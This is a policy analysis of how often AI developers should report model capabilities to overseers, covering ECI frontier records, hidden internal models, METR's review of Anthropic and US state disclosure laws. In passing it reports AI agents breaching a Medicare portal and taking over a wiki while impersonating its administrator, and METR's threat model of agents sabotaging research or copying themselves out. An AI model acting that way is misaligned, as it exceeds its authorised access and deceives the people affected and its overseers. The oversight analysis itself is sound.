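Overseers can reasonably rely on a thorough test for about four months, because the expected gain is modest and its range is fairly narrow. After a year, the range is too wide to be very useful. A result from a minimal setup may already be badly out of date when it is published, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores would differ on other tests, and on long tasks where a single mistake causes failure, they can rise much more steeply than on HumanEval.

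Gains also come in steps. Reasoning training produced about a tenfold gain in a single step, and a buffer large enough to cover that would lower the score at which safeguards start to 24%, even with quarterly reports. A developer could always use this larger buffer, but it would then restrict some models that are not dangerous. If it uses the smaller buffer, it should treat a finding as expired and test again whenever it applies more reinforcement learning, gives the model important new tools, or learns of software or a token budget that clearly beats the ones in its report.

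## The public record: how often and how far the frontier has moved

Any safety buffer depends on a guess about how fast capabilities will rise before the next report. The public record shows how fast they have risen. Epoch AI lists the models that had the highest ECI score on the day they came out. As of September 2026, its data showed 13 such models since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

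| Release date | Model | ECI | Rise on the previous record | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
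| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The record before o1-mini was 130.0, scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 20 June 2024. The 12 gaps between the 13 records, from shortest to longest, are 16, 23, 28, 42, 47, 49, 55, 56, 58, 61, 96 and 104 days. The median is 52 days.

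GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has lasted a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

The gaps are still irregular. The next record after Claude Fable 5 took almost three months. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee puts at 166, was out by 3 September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra. By late November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken both.

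The table uses release dates, which can hide progress. Epoch AI dates the first publication about o3 to 20 December 2024, three days after o1 came out, but OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025. The table shows no progress for 104 days after o1, even though OpenAI announced o3 near the start of that period.

### Replaying two years of reports

Suppose overseers had learned about the frontier only from scheduled reports, each giving the best ECI score on the last day of its period and arriving that same day. From June 2024 to June 2026, the best scores at the end of each quarter were 130.0, 136.6, 142.7, 144.6, 147.5, 150.0, 155.1, 158.6 and 162.5. With quarterly reports, overseers would have learned of each rise between consecutive scores all at once. Half-yearly reports would have given every second score, and yearly reports every fourth.

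| Reports | Records between reports, on average | Most records between reports | Largest unreported rise | Largest rise if reports fell on the worst dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Half-yearly | 3.3 | 4 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Yearly | 6.5 | 8 | 17.5 | 20.0 |

The largest half-year rise in the best score came in the second half of 2024, when it went from 130.0 to 142.7. It had risen only 3.8 points in the previous 15 months. On the curves that Epoch AI fits to individual benchmarks, the half-year rise takes a model's expected score from 4% to 36% on ARC-AGI and from 23% to 45% on WeirdML. An overseer who received half-yearly reports would have had no warning of this change between one report and the next.

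Quarterly reports would have split that rise in two, because o1-mini and o1 were released 96 days apart and no three-month interval could contain both releases. But a one-month reporting lag could have cancelled this advantage. If the company had run its tests on 5 September and 5 December 2024 and taken a month to report each time, overseers would have relied on the September results until 5 January. By then o1 had been out for almost three weeks, and the frontier was 12.7 points above the score in their latest report.

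Monthly reports would not have made the largest unreported rise any smaller, because o1-mini alone raised the record by 6.6 points. Ordinary releases can also add up to a rise that large. A report on 4 February 2026 would have been 6.6 points out of date by 4 May, after three such releases.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

The replay applies to the future only if the pace stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

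Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The other six were a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others; a line with at most one bend; and four curves that steepen at different rates. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted scores over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

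The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. In the September data, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and other models gained 6. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for other models was at 132.6. That one-off rise of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

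Scores on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

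How often developers need to report depends on the shape of the curve. If progress follows a straight line, the frontier moves the same number of points in every six months between reports, but if the curve steepens, an interval that was short enough in 2025 later becomes too long. Several steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, but the straight line has held up so far. Epoch AI still gave the pace as 14 points a year in November 2026.

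An earlier Epoch AI analysis of models up to November 2025 found that growth in the ECI had sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. This analysis and the later one both came more than a year after the acceleration they describe, and their dates for the ECI's acceleration differ by about five months.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have changed just as much. Its first headline figure, published in March 2025, was about seven months. Later figures depend on which years and tasks METR included.

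| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original set | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019 | Enlarged set | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged set | 2.9 months | 18 times |

The old figure of 165 days is just outside the new figure's confidence interval. The interval reflects chance variation within the enlarged task set but not the choice of tasks, so a regulator who uses it to set a schedule should leave a wider margin.

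The ECI and the time horizon show nearly the same recent pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes 130 days, and METR's figure for the doubling time is 131 days.

### What frequent scores can resolve

A rate of 14 points a year is 3.5 points a quarter, or 1.2 a month. The 90% interval around a recent leading model's score extends about 3 points either way. To compare two models, an overseer has to allow for both errors. If they are independent, they combine to

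√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points.

At the usual pace, the frontier takes 3.6 months to rise 4.2 points. Of the 13 records, only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous record by more than that. Somewhat smaller differences may also be real, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and the errors in their scores are probably not fully independent.

Overseers also want to know whether the pace has changed. Suppose they fit a straight line to n evenly spaced scores over W years, each with an interval of ±3 points. The 90% interval for the pace, in points a year, is then

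± (3/W) √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))).

| Length of the record | Quarterly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ± 17 | ± 16 |
| 6 months | ± 8.5 | ± 6.8 |
| 12 months | ± 3.8 | ± 2.7 |

If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, overseers could be confident of the change only when the interval was narrower than ±14 points a year. Three months of scores would be too few for that even with monthly tests, while six months would be enough with quarterly tests. Monthly tests would therefore cost up to three times as much and detect the change little sooner. These scores don't justify reporting more often than quarterly, but other benefits might, such as early notice that a new model exists or results from a test with much smaller errors.

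The scores also change after publication, because each new result that Epoch AI adds can shift the rest. In a version of the data from the summer of 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3. By those scores, Claude Fable 5 never held the record, and the table above would have 12 rows. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in Lee's article to 166 in the October newsletter. Under a rule that required a report whenever a model set a new record, a revision after the deadline could therefore change whether a report had been required.

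Other indices can differ on how far a new model is ahead. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on the ECI, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its own index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Ten weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with a model that scored 57, apparently because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outsiders estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's trend, but Anthropic's version of the ECI showed six months of progress in two months.

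### The objection about units

All of these calculations treat a point on the ECI as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes relates capability to benchmark scores. On the standard curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

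Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would give much the same overall picture. A bigger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks became only slightly harder but distinguished more finely between models, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress stalled. Epoch AI's method can detect this, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Benchmark design might also explain why the ECI and the time horizon sped up together in 2024, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

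Time horizons are also hard to convert into amounts of progress. If every extra hour represented the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Hardly anyone believes that, so METR and Epoch AI use the logarithm, but treating each doubling as an equal gain is also a choice.

Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change which model is ahead or when it took the lead. The objection therefore applies to the size of the unreported rise, but not to the number of records between reports. The count has a different weakness, as Lewis's discussion of rankings shows. A company could release a much stronger model all at once or as a hundred small upgrades, and the upgrades would produce a hundred records from the same progress. Overseers need both figures, and neither should be the only basis for a deadline.

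A higher score may also make little practical difference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any model.

### How far off a forecast would have been

The simplest way to update an old report is to extend a straight line through past records, and the ECI data show how accurate such a forecast would have been.

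In the summer of 2024 a forecaster would have had five records, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best-fitting line through them gives 129.8 for 17 December, 12.9 points below the 142.7 that o1 scored that day. A forecaster who ignored the long period when GPT-4 held the record and used only the faster pace from February to June 2024 would have predicted 135.6, which is still 7.1 points too low. o1's score was also unusually high compared with Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which includes releases up to February 2025. That line gives 134.3 for the same day, and the top of its 90% prediction interval is 139.2. o1-mini was within the interval, scoring 136.6 on a day when the top was 137.7.

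A year later the same method would have worked well. The line through the six records from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.0 points a year. It predicts all seven later records to within 2.4 points, and the largest error is an overestimate for GPT-5 Pro. For 9 June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, it gives 162.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Epoch AI's own line, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

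These scores are the values from September 2026, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different ones, but that can't explain a miss of 7 or 13 points. Extrapolation was accurate while developers kept improving one kind of model and failed when they introduced a new kind. Nothing in the earlier scores showed that the change was coming, so an overseer who relied on the trend would have been confident in a forecast that was about to fail. OpenAI had information that could have helped, because it knew that it was training models to reason at length.

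The series also gives a rough base rate for jumps. From March 2023 to June 2026, the arrival of reasoning models was the only time the record rose clearly further than the trend predicted. One jump in 3.2 years is a rate of 0.31 a year. With a single event, though, the true rate could be a good deal higher. If 4.7 jumps were likely in such a period, the chance of seeing at most one would be

e^(−4.7) (1 + 4.7) ≈ 5%,

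so a rate of up to about 1.5 a year is hard to rule out.

| Rate of jumps | Chance of a jump between quarterly reports | Half-yearly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 a year (as observed) | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| 1.5 a year (upper end) | 31% | 52% | 77% |

Both rates are below the two jumps a year used earlier to illustrate the theory. But they come from the ECI, which covers only released models and averages many benchmarks, smoothing out sudden gains in a single field. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose far more abruptly between July and September 2026 than the ECI did. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models struggled to beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at the start of a six-month period but won over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty by the end. An overseer worried about one dangerous ability should therefore expect jumps more often than the ECI suggests.

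## Case reports: capable models inside companies before the public knew

The ECI record dates each model from its release, but the developer had the model earlier. Outsiders usually can't tell how much earlier, though in a few cases someone has since revealed when training ended or when staff began using the model.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, roughly seven months later. According to the company's technical report, more than 50 outside experts helped test the model before release. The testers included the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of GPT-4's release, so for five weeks members of the public were using the most capable model available without knowing what it was.

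When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, it already had the stronger GPT-4, so the public debate that followed was about a model the company had surpassed. Quarterly reports covering unreleased models would have described GPT-4 at least twice before its release.

Outsiders learned of another advance almost at once. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that had ended three days earlier. Three former medallists had graded the proofs, and the score was high enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, released less than three weeks later, was a different model.

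Noam Brown, one of the researchers, wrote at the time that people at leading AI companies usually know what the frontier can do months before anyone else. This result was an exception. It surprised many of OpenAI's own staff, so an honest report at the end of June could easily have missed it. The announcement covered only one ability, so a regulator could not tell whether the new methods had also made the model better at hacking, for example.

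### Risks before release

AI companies have mostly run their safety tests just before public release, which makes sense if the danger comes from customers using the product. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that a powerful model can also harm people while it is still inside the company. A thief could steal its parameters, an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent working for the company could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Tests just before release would come too late to prevent these harms.

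METR recommended that companies test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and disclose those abilities even in unreleased models. It conceded that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. A confidential report to a regulator would preserve more of that protection than a public one.

METR also pointed out that even if a company stops its staff from using a model, somebody could still steal the parameters. By that reasoning, overseers need to hear about a model by the end of training, even if nobody is using it yet.

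### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public first heard of the model in late March, when draft documents leaked.

METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the announcement, according to *METR*, an entry in an online digest of the system card. On an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test those insights. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good and drew overconfident conclusions.

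METR was also studying the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, which includes almost three weeks when Anthropic's staff were definitely using Mythos Preview. METR published the report on 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

Even after the announcement, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws. The model is therefore missing from the list of models that set an ECI record on release. The only Claude model on that list, Claude Fable 5, came out at least 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

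Anthropic calculates a version of the ECI, the AECI, from its own benchmark results. A straight line through the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which would have taken Anthropic another five months at the earlier pace. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

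Some observers doubted that the jump was as large as it looked. Anthropic may have trained its models to do well on the kinds of benchmarks it uses internally, which could explain why outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the ordinary trend.

Others accepted the jump but expected it to be temporary. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, and one outside guess was that its training used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be more than ten times the upper limit that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave for most Claude models of 2026. If the extra compute explained the jump, progress would slow again once Anthropic had caught up with the industry's trend towards larger training runs.

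Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line, within the margin of error. Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before its staff could use Mythos Preview, so this result only weakly supports some people's conclusion that Mythos Preview had not sped up the company's research much.

Overseers needed to know who was right because the old reporting interval would still be adequate after a one-off jump, but they would need much more frequent reports if the pace had doubled.

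Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and then improved at the same pace as before. The scores of newer unreleased models made that argument hard to defend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. METR published those scores on 5 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

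### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR obtained the scores during its October assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

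According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also learned when most employees could first use each model. Those dates let it put released and unreleased models on a single timeline. METR did not test the unreleased models in this study, but it did test a snapshot of one in a separate evaluation before that model's release.

Evaluators usually get much less before a release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. That can be enough to judge a single model, but it is much harder to tell from this evidence whether the whole company is speeding up.

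METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate of 1.9 times as fast comes from the AECI alone. Its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier models' scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later pace look faster by comparison.

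The published benchmark results therefore make an acceleration likely but don't establish that the pace has doubled. METR based its conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

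METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right about both AI's share and the lack of a bottleneck, a reporting interval based on today's pace may soon be too long.

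METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Still, METR learned something from the visit that its specialists had not worked out from public information. According to Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

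A regulator who received Anthropic's internal scores every quarter might have noticed the acceleration around April 2026, six months after it began and seven months before METR published its assessment. This estimate assumes that Anthropic had a new leading model to report each quarter. It also assumes that the errors in ECI scores are representative, in which case about six months of quarterly scores are enough to notice that the pace has doubled.

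### How long models stay hidden

新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the unreleased Anthropic models that appear in METR's appendix. Anthropic trained Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best released model in the comparison, scored 174.5. Gaining those roughly four points would have taken Anthropic about three and a half months at its old pace and about two months at its new one.

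The public had heard of Model 2 sooner because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered it. A company can evidently tell overseers about a model without releasing it.

Several results from late 2026 also came from unreleased models. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers dated its initial assessment November, so the panel must have seen the work by the day of publication. The US standards agency, NIST, announced its own assessment on 3 December. On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology.

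A publication date shows only that a model had the ability by then. If the cryptography results came from Model 4, for example, Anthropic had finished the model one to three months before the papers came out. Some of that time would have gone into checking the proofs, which a regulator would want the company to do. But the regulator could have learned that the model existed before the checking was finished.

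| Model | Earliest documented date inside the company | Date the public learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 (attempted the problems) | 19 July 2025 | At least a few days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 at the latest (internal use) | 7 April 2026 (leak in late March) | At least 6 weeks to the announcement |
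| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 (training) | By 14 August 2026 | About 2 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 (training) | 5 November 2026 | About 1 to 9 weeks |

Averaging these gaps would be a mistake because the starting dates refer to different events, all five models come from two companies, and companies are more likely to publicise a model that did something remarkable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with more to hide might not have invited METR.

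The longest gaps are also the most likely to be missing from the public record. If half of all models stayed secret for one month and half for nine, outsiders who looked at models finished two to six months ago would know only about the first half. They would conclude that models stay secret for a month, when the average is five. METR's appendix also lists a model that Anthropic trained in 2022 and never released. Disclosed cases show that a seven-month gap is possible, but they can't rule out longer ones or show how many capable models remain hidden.

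Even a short gap between a company's internal and public models matters when progress is fast. At the pace since 2023, internal models that are six weeks ahead have a time horizon about 1.25 times as long as the public ones, and those seven months ahead have one about three times as long.

A constant delay would not change the pace of progress that outsiders measure, because every model would appear equally late. But if the delay grew from one month to four over a year, twelve months of progress would take fifteen months to appear, and the pace would look 20% slower. Companies that kept their best models secret for increasingly long periods could appear to slow down even while their research was speeding up. Outsiders could correct for this by measuring progress from the dates when companies first used each model internally.

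### The August report

A report can arrive on schedule and still give overseers the wrong impression. Anthropic's August report described the company's position on 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

The public version of the report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this. METR had access to a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would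 have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

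Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.3 or 1.97. It would need to report about twice as often at 1.97 as at 1.3. Giving an estimate with a range would have been much more useful than saying which side of the threshold the company was on.

METR published its review 113 days after the date the report described. If the AECI was rising at 1.9 times its old pace of 13.6 points a year, it rose by about 8 points in that time, which is more than Mythos Preview's distance above the trend. Anthropic trained Models 3 and 4 in the meantime.

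The same thing had happened earlier in the year. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) published its review of the report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, which the report had not included. But it found the report's evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

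METR's *Updates* lists another review on 20 October, covering the August report's section on misalignment. All three reviews came out roughly ten to fourteen weeks after the reports they examined. If companies reported every quarter and reviews took that long, overseers would get the independent check on one report around when the next was due. To get it sooner, they would need to begin the review before the report was published, or check a few important claims first and leave the rest for later.

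### Late notice of incidents

An incident can reveal a new ability between scheduled reports, but only if the company discloses it promptly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, at least nine weeks later. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

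If developers reported quarterly with a one-month lag, overseers would learn of an event about eleven weeks after it happened, on average. The notice to Australia may have taken longer, even though an intrusion into a government system is among the easiest reporting triggers to define.

OpenAI was slow to disclose another case. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. On 26 May they began posing as one of the site's administrators. The public heard about it in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months.

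A rule requiring notice within days of discovery would have shortened the delay in the wiki case, if OpenAI did know that early. It would not help with an intrusion the company hasn't noticed, so the company also needs to monitor its agents closely enough to detect intrusions.

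## Legal texts: what governments require and by when

Laws in California and the European Union already require AI developers to disclose information about their most capable models at set times. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets a deadline for a company to describe what its best model can do if it keeps that model internal, though the American laws come fairly close.

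### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

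A large developer must publish a report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this with the EU's rules, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

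SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. Use by the company's own staff therefore never triggers a release report, however long it lasts. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview probably does, because the selected organisations were using the model to find flaws in software.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. This is the only clause that requires companies to report on unreleased models at regular intervals, so it matters how much the clause leaves unspecified.

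The company can replace the three months with "another reasonable schedule". It has to notify the office in writing but doesn't need its approval. If a company thought one summary a year was reasonable, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it wasn't.

The company also has a lot of control over whether there is anything to summarise, because SB 53 sets no date for the assessments. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" (a term SB 53 doesn't define) inside the company. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state could therefore enforce a promise to assess every new model before staff use it, but it would have little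 to enforce if the promise were vaguer.

Even a summary sent promptly may reveal little about capability, because it describes risk. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Doubling the speed of AI research doesn't meet this definition by itself. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would belong in a summary only if Anthropic thought it made one of those harms more likely.

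The compute threshold may exclude more models than the legislature expected. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish counted compute the way SB 53 does, most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. In that case, they were not frontier models in California, and the law required neither a release report nor a quarterly summary for them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company might not.

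The problem will grow as training methods become more efficient. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions, but its recommendations do not change the law by themselves. The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a well-funded company with no revenue could train a record-breaking model and would not have to send the state any summaries.

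SB 53 also requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and includes theft of a model's parameters or loss of control only if either results in death or bodily injury. It also includes catastrophic harm and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

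The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent would probably not have qualified, even if it had happened in California. The theft of a company's best model would probably not qualify either, unless somebody was hurt as a result. But SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes thefts that lead to loss of property.

The office may share the quarterly summaries only with staff who have a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 explicitly allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government but has no matching provision for the summaries, so one state office could know about a powerful internal model without federal evaluators being told.

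### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's wording, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the revenue test and the definition of deployment.

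Most of the changes help the overseer. A company needs approval from a new office within the Department of Financial Services to send summaries less often than every three months. The office can share the summaries with other parts of government. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations. It could probably use this power, without new legislation, to require companies to give notice whenever they start using a new model internally.

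The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company based in California could therefore keep an unreleased model away from staff and computers in New York and argue that the Act did not apply to it until release.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It also calls for summaries every three months and incident reports within 72 hours, but its drafting is less clear. A developer may specify another reasonable schedule and communicate it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The agency might have to agree to the schedule or only to the updates. If it has to agree only to the updates, the developer has nearly as much freedom as in California.

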